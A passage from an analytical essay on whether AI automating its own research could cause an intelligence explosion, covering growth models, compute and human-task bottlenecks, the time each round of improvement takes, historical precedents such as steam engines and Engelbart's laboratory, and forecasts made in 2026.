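The absence of an explosion doesn't settle it either, because Bloom and colleagues based their measure of research effort on spending. A sum that would have hired one engineer counted as one researcher in any year, even if the company spent it on computers that had become thousands of times faster. If computers did a share f of the research, real effort was proportional to spending × A^f, and with λ at 1 the equation becomes

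growth rate = spending × A^f / A^β = spending / A^(β−f)

The historical figure of 0.2 is therefore β − f, not β. If computers did some of the research, ideas must have become harder to find at a faster rate than 0.2 implies. The next table shows what different shares of research done by computers would imply, including how fast density would have doubled if spending had grown at the same rate but the computers used in research had never improved.

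| Share of chip research done by computers | β | Doubling time without better computers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2 | 2 years |
| 10% | 0.3 | 3 years |
| 20% | 0.4 | 4 years |
| 40% | 0.6 | 6 years |

Every row fits the same history of steady doubling every two years. In the third row, the loop doubles the pace of Moore's law without causing an explosion, because f is only half of β. So the record of chips doesn't refute the model, but it changes what the 20% threshold means. AI would have to take over a fifth of hardware research on top of whatever share computers were already doing.

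### The colliery engine in the same scheme

A Newcomen engine pumped water but did no research, so the automated share of engine research was zero, and dividing that share by any β also gives zero. The engine could lead to better engines only through the economic loop, which worked through cheaper coal or the money that mine owners spent on engines.

Cunningham and colleagues' rule of multiplying the steps shows roughly how weak the route through cheaper coal was. Fuel was about 6% of a mine's costs, so an engine that used 1% less fuel cut the cost of coal by at most 0.06%. If β was 1, the loop could sustain itself only if that 0.06% made engines improve more than 1% faster, so each 1% fall in the cost of coal would have had to speed up improvement by about 17%. Cheaper coal may well have slowed improvement instead, since the best work on fuel efficiency happened where coal was expensive.

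Collieries' spending on engines probably did more, because it kept skilled builders in business. But that spending depended mainly on demand for coal, which better engines did little to change.

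## Compute, remaining human tasks and the time each round takes

The simplest form of the growth equation assumes that AI researchers need nothing except chips to run on, and that each improvement immediately helps with the next. Real AI research also needs computing power for experiments, depends on people for some of the work, and has to wait for new models to finish training. Any of these could keep a loop from speeding up, even one with r above 1.

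### More researchers, the same chips

Suppose a laboratory with 100 researchers and a fixed number of chips adds 900 AI researchers. The laboratory learns nothing extra if the AI researchers can only join the queue to run experiments, but it learns more if they can pick better experiments or work out some answers without running one.

Economists describe such cases with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A common formula is

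research effort = [½ × labour^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × computing^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Labour and computing both start at 1. The table shows what happens to research effort if labour grows and computing doesn't.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

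When σ is below 1, the scarcer input puts a ceiling on research effort. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a 2025 research note from Forethought, gives a ceiling of about 30 for a σ of 0.83. It also quotes Epoch AI's view that nobody has a good estimate of how strongly experiments and ideas depend on each other.

A ceiling of 32 would still allow a burst of progress. Suppose that software quality was doubling every year, that β is 1, and that many AI researchers suddenly made progress 32 times as fast. The pace would fall as ideas got harder to find, and would return to its old level once software was 32 times as good. Software would get that good in about 17 months, compared with five years at the old pace.

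Whether progress could keep accelerating after that depends on σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the conditions in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If σ is above 1, progress keeps accelerating as long as r is above 1. If σ equals 1, r is multiplied by labour's share of research effort, which is why it fell by two-thirds in Ho and Whitfill's formula. If σ is below 1, progress keeps accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as the technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

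### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ, using data through 2024 on DeepMind (from 2014), OpenAI (from 2016), Anthropic (from 2022) and DeepSeek (from 2023). Over that period computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If computing and labour are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using far more computing per employee. If they are complements, meaning each is of little use without the other, the ratio should have changed much less.

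Whitfill and Wu get a σ of 2.58 in their first version, which counts raw computing power. A company with that σ uses about six times as much computing per employee when pay doubles relative to the price of computing. Labour and computing would then be strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not necessarily stop a software-driven explosion.

The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the latest models. Training runs grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive, even though computing got cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero corresponds to the first row of the table, where extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

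The data are not enough to determine which version is right. Computing per employee rose enormously between 2014 and 2024, either because computing became cheaper or because useful experiments became larger. Both happened at the same time, and the study has only 27 yearly observations to separate their effects. One check supports the second version. If raw computing was what mattered, accounting for the size of training runs should have left σ unchanged, but it fell sharply.

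But the second version also relies on weaker data. Companies rarely publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

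The first estimate is not very solid either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 means there is a ceiling again. By the formula above, the ceiling would be around 300 times the original effort, so it might not matter for a long time.

Both versions also rely on data about human researchers from before AI did much of the research, so they cannot show what would happen if a company had a thousand times as many researchers per chip. Ho and Whitfill propose testing this directly by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much progress they make.

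### Learning from small experiments

If a company can predict how a method will work at full size from an experiment a thousandth as large, the chips for one full-size experiment can run a thousand small ones. Human researchers already save computing this way, so the saving doesn't remove the ceiling by itself. To remove it, AI would have to extrapolate better than people do, and keep improving. With a σ of 0.5, for example, unlimited labour can only double research effort. If AI got ten times as many useful experiments from the same chips, the ceiling would rise from 2 times the original research effort to 20 times.

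A key crux, according to Josephson's Epoch AI article *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, is whether important improvements carry over from small models to large ones. The record is mixed, since small experiments would have understated the transformer's value and overstated the value of the method Anthropic's agents found in April 2026.

Chan and colleagues list other ways around a shortage of computing power. AI researchers could concentrate on approaches that need less of it, or on improvements that need no experiments. Better software could also reduce the computing power each experiment needs.

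Reducing the computing that experiments need may help less than one would expect. Suppose a new training method halves the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. The laboratory can then repeat last year's experiments with half as much computing. But it will also use the method to train a better model, and an experiment at the new model's scale will need as much computing as before. Whitfill and Wu therefore leave this saving out of their count of full-size experiments. The saving helps only if experiments at last year's level are still informative.

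A company with a fixed stock of chips can't use the same chip to run an AI researcher and that researcher's experiment at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues treat the computing needed to run AI researchers, to run experiments and to train models as separate possible bottlenecks, along with human labour and data.

### When people still do a tenth of the work

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, its steps have to happen one after another, and AI takes over all but 10 days of the work. If AI is ten times as fast as people, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, a speed-up of 5.3 times. If AI is 100 times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days. Even if AI needs no time at all, the human work still takes 10 days, so the speed-up can't exceed tenfold. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

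The limit can be looser if the work doesn't have to happen in sequence. Extra work by AI may partly make up for a shortage of human work, and people whose tasks AI has taken over can help with the tasks that remain. The next table shows the largest possible increase in research output if AI did nine-tenths of the tasks and was infinitely productive at them. σ measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another.

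| σ between tasks | People stay on their own tasks | Everyone moves to the remaining tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.61 | 37 | 370 |

If people do a share h of the tasks, the ceiling is (1/h)^(σ/(1−σ)) when nobody changes tasks and (1/h)^(1/(1−σ)) when everyone whose task was automated moves to the remaining human tasks. The second formula comes from Tadepalli, whose main calculation uses a σ of 0.61.

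Reassigning people helps with only some tasks. Ten people can review roughly ten times as much code as one person, but ten research directors won't choose a direction ten times as fast. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of inverting a matrix, which a computer can do almost instantly, although a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

### Weak links

Jones calls such tasks weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the idea to the American economy with a σ of 0.3. Software makes up about 2% of the economy. If AI did everything software does, but with infinite productivity, and nothing else changed, total output would rise by less than 1%. If AI did the same for half of all paid labour, which is about a third of the economy, output would rise by just under 20%.

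They also estimate that since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Yet by their estimate, if businesses had stopped giving new tasks to machines in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in private-sector productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Improving machines at the tasks they already do soon stops raising productivity much.

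These figures depend on when each task was automated. Jones and Tonetti got the dates by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic". If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum lead of machines over people in the private sector falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation speeds up research, which leads to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth in income per person reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite around 2060. But if a few per cent of tasks always need a person, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which they assume is 0.5% a year.

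Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. History can't settle this disagreement, because even the faster scenario bases its pace on an industry that people were automating before modern AI.

The forecasts are also of little use for predicting AI research on its own. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay human for decades include rewiring an old building and looking after a patient with dementia. Relying on people for those tasks holds back the economy but doesn't delay a training run. AI could therefore become far more capable than people at research while economic growth stayed modest for years. That would not count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's definition, which uses economic output.

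### Automating tasks faster than they hold research back

Davidson and colleagues reached their threshold of 13% automation by assuming a σ of 1 between tasks, so that no task could hold back the rest. The simulation that reached infinite output within six years also left out weak links. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language account of the same research, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues accept that weak links matter. As the number of AI workers grows, each one adds less, and the growth they cause trails off.

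They reply that fast enough automation can offset this. The ceilings in the table above are for a human share of one-tenth. With a σ of 0.5 and people free to move, the ceiling is 100 at that share, 400 if the share falls to a twentieth, and 1,600 at a fortieth. Research could still accelerate even if people always had something left to do, as long as the human share kept shrinking quickly enough and there was enough AI labour to take advantage of the higher ceiling.

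Tadepalli estimates whether the share of AI research that needs people is shrinking fast enough. The estimate uses METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete in half its attempts. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 131 days. Judging by the mix of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more computing power.

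Even excluding the computing part, each doubling of all the research done so far shrinks the human share by a factor of about 2.5. With a σ of 0.61, that raises the ceiling about 11-fold, and doubling it would be enough to sustain acceleration. In 80% of Tadepalli's simulations, how fast AI became cheaper to run was a tighter limit than how fast it took over tasks. The uncertainty is large, though, and human tasks still prevented an explosion in some simulations.

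This is a useful answer to Jones and Tonetti, but it assumes that how long a task takes a person is the only thing that makes it hard for AI. Choosing a research direction might take a person an hour and still be among the last tasks to be automated.

A company or government might also choose to reserve some tasks for people. Ord mentions human control, limits on how much capability can rise in a month, and compulsory pauses as ways to make recursive self-improvement safer. If people have to approve each training run, better models won't remove that step, and the time approval takes would set a minimum length for each round of the loop.

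### Generation time

Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time one round of the loop takes. He borrows the term from fields such as epidemiology, where it means the time between one infection and the next. The growth equation has no generation time, because it treats improvement as continuous. In practice, a better training method can't contribute to the next improvement until someone has used it to train a model.

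Ord proves that growth can reach infinity by a finite date only if the gains add up without limit and infinitely many rounds fit in before that date. The time each round takes must therefore shrink towards zero fast enough to keep the total finite. Rounds of 12 months, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on all fit into 24 months. But if the rounds take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on (a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of the first), the total time grows without limit, and only finitely many rounds fit before any date.

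Bigger gains per round can't make capability infinite in a finite time if the rounds take too long. Suppose each round takes three months and squares a system's capability, starting from 2. Capability rises to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 by the end of the first year. After two years it is a number with 78 digits. This growth is faster than any exponential, but capability is still finite on every date.

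The time capability takes to double can be misleading here, because it shrinks toward zero while the generation time stays at three months. In the first round of this example, capability doubles once in three months. In the fourth round it doubles eight times, or about once every 11 days.

Ord's r is 1 + λ − β, the power of A in the growth equation once AI does all the research. The conversion from the r used here is

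Ord's r = 1 + β × (r − 1)

For the run with r = 2 and β = 0.5 in the earlier table, Ord's r is 1.5. In that run, infinitely many doublings fitted into 41 months. If no round could take less than three months, at most 13 rounds would fit into that time, and quality would still be finite at the end.

Faster growth from one period to the next therefore doesn't imply that growth will become infinite. Ord gives the example of a system that improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, the system would outgrow any exponential but remain finite at every date.

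### Solomonoff's shrinking rounds

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff expected self-improving AI to arrive 5 to 10 years after a general theory of how machines solve problems. In his model, as Ord describes it, computers were doubling in speed about every two years. If AI did the research that kept this going, each doubling would make the researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling would take half as long.

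| Doubling | Time it takes | Total time so far |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 years | 2 years |
| Second | 1 year | 3 years |
| Third | 6 months | 3.5 years |
| Fourth | 3 months | 3.75 years |
| Tenth | 1.4 days | Just under 4 years |
| Twentieth | 2 minutes | Just under 4 years |

After four years, computers would be infinitely fast. The model leaves out the growing difficulty of chip research, but adding it doesn't change the outcome much. If β is 0.2, each doubling takes 57% as long as the one before, and computers become infinitely fast after 4.7 years instead of 4. If β is 0.4, this happens after 5.9 years.

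The time it takes to make a chip matters much more. By the twentieth doubling, a factory would have two minutes to produce a new generation of chips and install them in the computers designing the next one. Suppose instead that no generation can take less than a year. The first doubling takes two years and every later one takes one year, so computers are 8 times as fast after four years, compared with 4 times at the ordinary pace. From then on their speed doubles every year, which is twice the ordinary pace but no longer accelerating.

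### From prompts to chip factories

The loops in AI research differ widely in how long each round takes. Ord's examples range from seconds, for redesigning the software that surrounds a model, to decades, for replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips. Few companies publish exact figures, and Ord suggests governments could require the leading ones to report how long their main rounds of training take.

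The table uses Forethought's figure of three months for a training run and a rough figure for chips based on how long Google's TPUs took to reach customers. The figures of one month for post-training and five years for a factory are guesses. Post-training is the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems.

| What each round changes | Length of a round | Rounds in five years | Gain per round for a tenfold improvement |
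|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tools | Seconds to hours | Tens of thousands or more | Far below 1% |
| Post-training | 1 month | 60 | 4% |
| The whole model, in a full training run | 3 months | 20 | 12% |
| The chip | 2.5 years | 2 | 3.2-fold |
| The factory | 5 years | 1 | 10-fold |

A loop with short rounds needs only a tiny gain from each one, but those gains may soon run out. An agent that keeps rewriting its own prompts and tools still uses the same model, and Ord thinks such a loop would probably level off quickly. The compiler that compiles itself is an extreme case, since its rounds may take minutes and it stops improving after the second. To keep improving, the fast loops need new models from the slower ones.

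In line with this pattern, Forethought puts the chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50%, compared with 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are subjective estimates, but they suggest that the loops most likely to keep accelerating are also the slowest.

AI could shorten some rounds. More efficient software could make training runs faster, and AI could take over the planning and testing between them. Forethought acknowledges that months-long training runs would slow an explosion, but thinks plausible workarounds could still allow one. A laboratory could also train a smaller model to shorten the run, though each round might then bring less improvement.

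Ord expects the time each round takes to fall substantially and then stop falling. On this view, progress would accelerate while rounds were getting shorter, grow at a fast exponential rate once they stopped getting shorter, and level off when improvements ran out. The exponential growth could still be extreme. If each round took a month and doubled capability, capability would rise about 4,000-fold in a year. Even if the loop only made AI research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

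## Arguments from precedent and how well they hold

In late 2008, when AI systems could do almost no research, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether a self-improving AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Both looked for precedents, and people still use versions of their arguments.

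### Engelbart's laboratory

Hanson began by observing that tools help improve other tools, often in circles. Tool A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. Sometimes a circle sets off a burst of mutual improvement, but the burst usually ends quickly. By Hanson's count, no more than three such bursts in human history have had a large and lasting effect on world economic growth.

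Hanson then imagined a company called UberTool. It keeps its best tools to itself and uses them to build better ones, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real attempt Hanson knew of was by Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at solving hard problems, including the problem of building better computer tools. His team built a working system and in 1968 showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. As far as Hanson could tell, the tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson thought that good tools depend on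 thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Since Engelbart's team had not outpaced that community, he doubted that a small team of AIs would.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak because people still did the thinking. A computer could help a writer cut and paste, but it couldn't improve the parts of the brain that come up with good arguments. If Engelbart expected a 20% gain in productivity but overestimated tenfold the share of work spent struggling with the typewriter, the actual gain would be 2%. The team also relied on the rest of the world for most of its technology. If a group produces 1% of the progress it uses, making the group 50% more productive speeds up that progress by only 0.5%. The fuel saving at a coal mine was small for the same reason.

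There are other explanations for Engelbart's failure. *Explaining The Neglect of Doug Engelbart's Vision* (2013) quotes the computer scientist Alan Kay as saying that Engelbart was trying to make a violin, and that most people don't want to learn the violin. That may explain why the public didn't take up the system, but Engelbart's own team had learned to use it. The loss of funding also makes it hard to know how far the team would have got. With so many possible causes, we can't tell from this one case which of them would also hold back AI.

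Engelbart's example is also a better test of whether one group can advance faster than everyone else than of whether a whole field can speed up. Hanson argued that farming and industry had favoured single winners less than the origin of life did, mainly because information leaked between competitors. If AI companies keep learning from each other, AI progress could accelerate without any one company getting far ahead.

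### Using computers and running on them

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from the same debate, Yudkowsky compared a weak loop to a person who buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 interest every year. The bond raises the person's income once, and that income compounds only if the person reinvests the interest.

Yudkowsky suggested a similar test for chips, in which Intel's engineers received computers from ten years in the future but no knowledge of how to make them. He guessed that the time chips took to double in power would fall from 18 months to perhaps 17. One reader objected that the engineers could not simulate a modern chip on ten-year-old computers. Yudkowsky thought Intel could do it by linking many old machines, but admitted knowing little about how the company worked.

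Yudkowsky's guess of 17 months probably understates the speedup. At 18 months per doubling, computers improve about 100-fold in ten years. If computers did a fifth of chip research, which is near the top of the plausible range, the growth equation implies that research effort would rise by 100^0.2, or about 2.5 times, and the next doubling would take about 7 months. It would take 17 months only if computers did a little over 1% of the research. The equation probably exaggerates the effect of a sudden jump, since the engineers would soon be waiting for factories and materials, so the true figure may be between 7 and 17 months.

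Yudkowsky then imagined that the engineers were software running on the chips they designed. Chips six doublings ahead would make these engineers 64 times as fast, and each doubling would take half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's model. Yudkowsky distinguished this from Intel's engineers using computers.

Yudkowsky didn't think this was a realistic picture of the future. Hanson objected that the model left out things that even the simplest growth models include, and that a loop of causes that reinforce each other need not accelerate. Hanson was right about the loop, because growing difficulty can cancel out the feedback. But Yudkowsky had found an important difference between AI and earlier computers, since faster chips had never before made the researchers themselves faster.

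### Science as a self-improving system

The AI researcher François Chollet made a broader argument from precedent in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). Chollet wrote that self-improving systems are everywhere and that none of them explodes. Better robots make better robots, empires use their power to expand, and investors reinvest their profits. Science, which may be the closest comparison to a self-improving AI, produces knowledge and tools that help scientists discover more. Chollet argued that bottlenecks, diminishing returns and reactions from the rest of the world slow these systems, so they tend to improve linearly or along an S-curve.

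Chollet made the argument about science earlier, in *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012). The number of scientists grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century, but Chollet judged that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before.

To explain this, Chollet simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrived one at a time and picked the discoveries that gave them the most impact for their effort. On average, the first researcher earned 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet then modelled an AI that used its discoveries to speed up its own research. Each discovery had a fixed fraction of the impact of the one before, and the AI's progress fell towards zero.

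The simulation doesn't support that last step. If impact fell by a constant factor, the third researcher would have earned about 120 points, not 246. The results fit much better with a rule in which doubling the total impact takes four times the effort. In the growth equation, that corresponds to a β of 2 and an r of 0.5. An AI whose research effort grew in proportion to what it had discovered would then advance at a constant speed, neither exploding nor stagnating, until it started to run out of discoveries. Chollet also says that the random values were chosen for lack of data, so real fields could behave quite differently.

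Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet's 2017 essay in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had claimed that no complex real system grows by a constant percentage, and Yudkowsky cited the world economy as a counterexample. This is a fair answer, but steady exponential growth is not an explosion, and the economy achieved it with ever more people and research.

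Yudkowsky also argued that we can learn little about the speed of a new feedback loop from the existence of slow ones. Compound interest and nuclear chain reactions are both feedback loops, but familiarity with the first would do little to prepare someone for the speed of the second.

Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet is strongest on the claim that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who thought 1,000 times as fast as humans but had to wait for experiments, and who might still make progress 50 times as fast. The figure of 50 is a guess, but we can't rule it out from the history of science, because scientists' brains have always run at about the same speed.

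Yudkowsky's own precedent was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go by playing against itself and surpassed all human players in three days. It shows that the pace of human learning does not limit machines. But every game of Go ends with a clear result that takes very little computing to obtain, while much of AI research requires expensive experiments.

METR's estimate that AI help caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic also counts against Chollet's claim about brains. If extra AI labour speeds up research, a shortage of human labour must have been holding it back. Chollet's broader point, that other bottlenecks will take over, could still be right. Nathan Lambert takes a similar view in *Lossy self-improvement*. He predicts that AI models will become central to AI development, but that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

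### Slow engines and slow factories

In a 2024 essay for Roots of Progress, Jason Crawford imagined an observer in 1712 who saw Newcomen's engine and predicted that engines would replace horses. The observer would have been right, but farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years later. Steam engines took more than fifty years to become common in factories and about a hundred to move people and goods. At first, railways increased the demand for horses, which carried goods to and from the stations. Crawford thought AI might eventually bring sustained economic growth of more than 10% a year, but guessed the transition would take decades.

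Crawford's examples involve two kinds of delay. Much of the delay with steam came from the engine itself, which burned too much fuel, weighed too much for a vehicle and could not turn a wheel smoothly. Faster research would have shortened that delay. The electric motor was available in the late nineteenth century but took about fifty years to transform factories, partly because owners had to redesign them. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor and rearranging the floor to suit the work, and a better motor would not have helped much with that.

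Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to meet the second kind of delay. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

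This is a plausible forecast for hospitals and law firms, but a software loop needs only a few AI companies to change how they work, and those companies can adopt a new model before anyone else has access to it. The technology itself can also improve quickly. In 2024, Crawford's essay described AI as a useful coding assistant with little memory and little ability to plan. Two years later, AI was writing most of Anthropic's code and leading about a quarter of its research and development.

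But AI companies may also be slow to reorganise around AI. Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in October even though AI wrote most of its production code. Google may have adopted AI without changing how it works, like a factory owner who replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old layout. Weaker models or a shortage of chips could also explain the result. Slow adoption by other organisations could hold AI companies back too, because their customers help pay for the chips.

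### A growing share of the work

The main reply to these precedents, made by Chan and colleagues, is that AI may do much more of the work of making its successor than earlier technologies did. As AI takes over more research tasks, each improvement in AI speeds up a larger share of the research.

A simple case shows why this could matter. Suppose β is 0.5, λ is 1, and the number of people and chips stays fixed. The table shows what happens if AI does different shares of the research:

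| Share done by AI | Each doubling of quality takes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.23 times as long as the last | Progress slows |
| 50% | As long as the last | Growth is steady |
| 80% | 0.81 times as long as the last | Progress accelerates |

A long record of a technology stuck at supplying 20% of its own inputs would be no evidence of what happens at 80%. Most of the historical loops were stuck at a low share or did no research at all.

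Chips are an awkward case for this argument because computers' share of design work did grow. But as chips became more complex, designing them also required new work, such as verification. AI could likewise automate most of the tasks researchers do today and still leave people with a large share of the tasks that matter once it has done so.

AI's share does seem to be growing much faster, at least at Anthropic. Chan and colleagues add that once AI does all the research, even the current rate of efficiency gains would expand the AI workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much. But they say there is no good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, and the history of other technologies can't provide it.

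### Which cases to count

All of these arguments rely on a handful of examples. The most obvious technological loops are steam pumps, boring machines, machine tools, robots, solar panels, breeder reactors, chip design software and compilers. Feedback didn't cause an explosion in any of them. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much that record tells us about the next case. If something has happened in *m* out of *n* similar cases, the rule puts the chance that it will happen next time at (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 2). (Yudkowsky used the rule as an example in his reply to Chollet.)

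| Cases counted | Explosions | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| The eight technologies | 0 of 8 | 10% |
| The eight, plus Hanson's three bursts | 3 of 11 | 31% |
| A hundred ordinary loops, plus Hanson's three | 3 of 103 | 4% |

These percentages show how much the answer depends on which cases we count, and none of them is a serious forecast for AI. Hanson's three bursts lasted far longer than an intelligence explosion would, so it is debatable whether they belong on the list. But if we leave them out, the list may miss loops that change the whole economy, because historians may classify those as eras instead of technologies.

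The rule also assumes that the cases are alike and independent. Steam pumps and Wilkinson's boring machine were part of the same industrial change, and compilers and chip design software both depended on computers, so there are probably fewer than eight independent pieces of evidence.

The list also contains too many successes, because people remember technologies that spread widely, such as steam engines and computers. In one respect this helps the sceptics, since even these successes didn't lead to explosive growth. But it also makes self-supply look like a better route to growth than it is, because we forget the loops that produced little. Yudkowsky mentioned one, an early AI program called Eurisko that revised its own rules and, like Engelbart's laboratory, got little further improvement from doing so.

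Newcomen engines and computers are also not clean examples of technologies that began by supplying their own inputs. The first Newcomen engine was probably at a tin mine rather than a coal mine, and computers calculated artillery tables before they helped to design other computers.

Many comparisons also confuse how quickly people adopt a technology with how quickly it improves. Newcomen engines took decades to spread through a county, but that is little evidence of how fast engine design improved. The fuel efficiency of steam engines rose about 15-fold between the early eighteenth and early twentieth centuries, so it doubled about every fifty years. Estimates suggest that the efficiency of AI software has been doubling about once a year or faster. AI software could therefore take decades to spread, as steam engines did, even while improving at least fifty times as fast.

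A fair sample would start with a list that someone drew up without knowing which technologies would succeed, such as every type of machine on sale in a given year. It would include failures and obscure products, as well as technologies that did not supply their own inputs, for comparison. In Britain, for example, productivity grew far faster in cotton textiles than in coal mining, even though the mines produced the fuel for their own pumps.

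For each case, researchers would need to know how much of its own research the technology did, how long each round took, how fast spending on research grew, and whether progress sped up by more than the extra spending could explain. Few historical records contain all of that. Even a perfect sample might not include a technology that did most of its own research.

### Forecasts for the next few years

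Recent forecasts rely much more on AI's own record than on the history of other technologies. The clearest example is *Automating AI Research* (2026), in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave a probability of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement.

Clark's case rests on trends across many tests. On SWE-Bench, which uses real software problems, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. On a test of reproducing published research, it rose from 21.5% to 95.5% in fifteen months. The length of tasks that models could complete with 50% reliability rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026. Clark doubted that AI could yet produce radically new ideas, but argued that AI research rarely needs them, because most of the work is making a system larger, finding out what breaks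 and fixing it.

Clark has a financial interest in the subject. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it prepared to sell shares in November. But the test scores are public, and Clark describes the conclusion as reluctant. The larger weakness is that high scores on separate tasks don't show that a system can do the whole job. Clark's forecast also concerns whether AI could do the research alone, not whether progress would then accelerate.

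Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, is more sceptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

Clark gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor by the same deadline for which Erdil gives a 20% chance that an explosion will have produced AI better than any human expert. Someone could accept both numbers by believing that, if the first event happens by then, there is a one in three chance that the second will have happened too.

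Erdil's doubts have been more about bottlenecks than historical parallels. In 2025, Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reported Erdil's view that automated research would not achieve much without more computing power, and that AI has to observe the real world because it can't work out all the details by reasoning. Those objections still apply. But Erdil also said then that AI was very far from doing even fairly simple software engineering on its own, which was no longer true about a year later.

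Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, now expects faster progress than Crawford, who expects it to take decades. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

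Mathematics is also a precedent, and in most respects a more relevant one than the steam engine, because the same technology transformed it only months earlier. However, a computer can check a formal proof quickly, while testing a new way of training a large model may take weeks of computing. Progress in mathematics is therefore better evidence that AI will have good research ideas than that it will be able to test them quickly.
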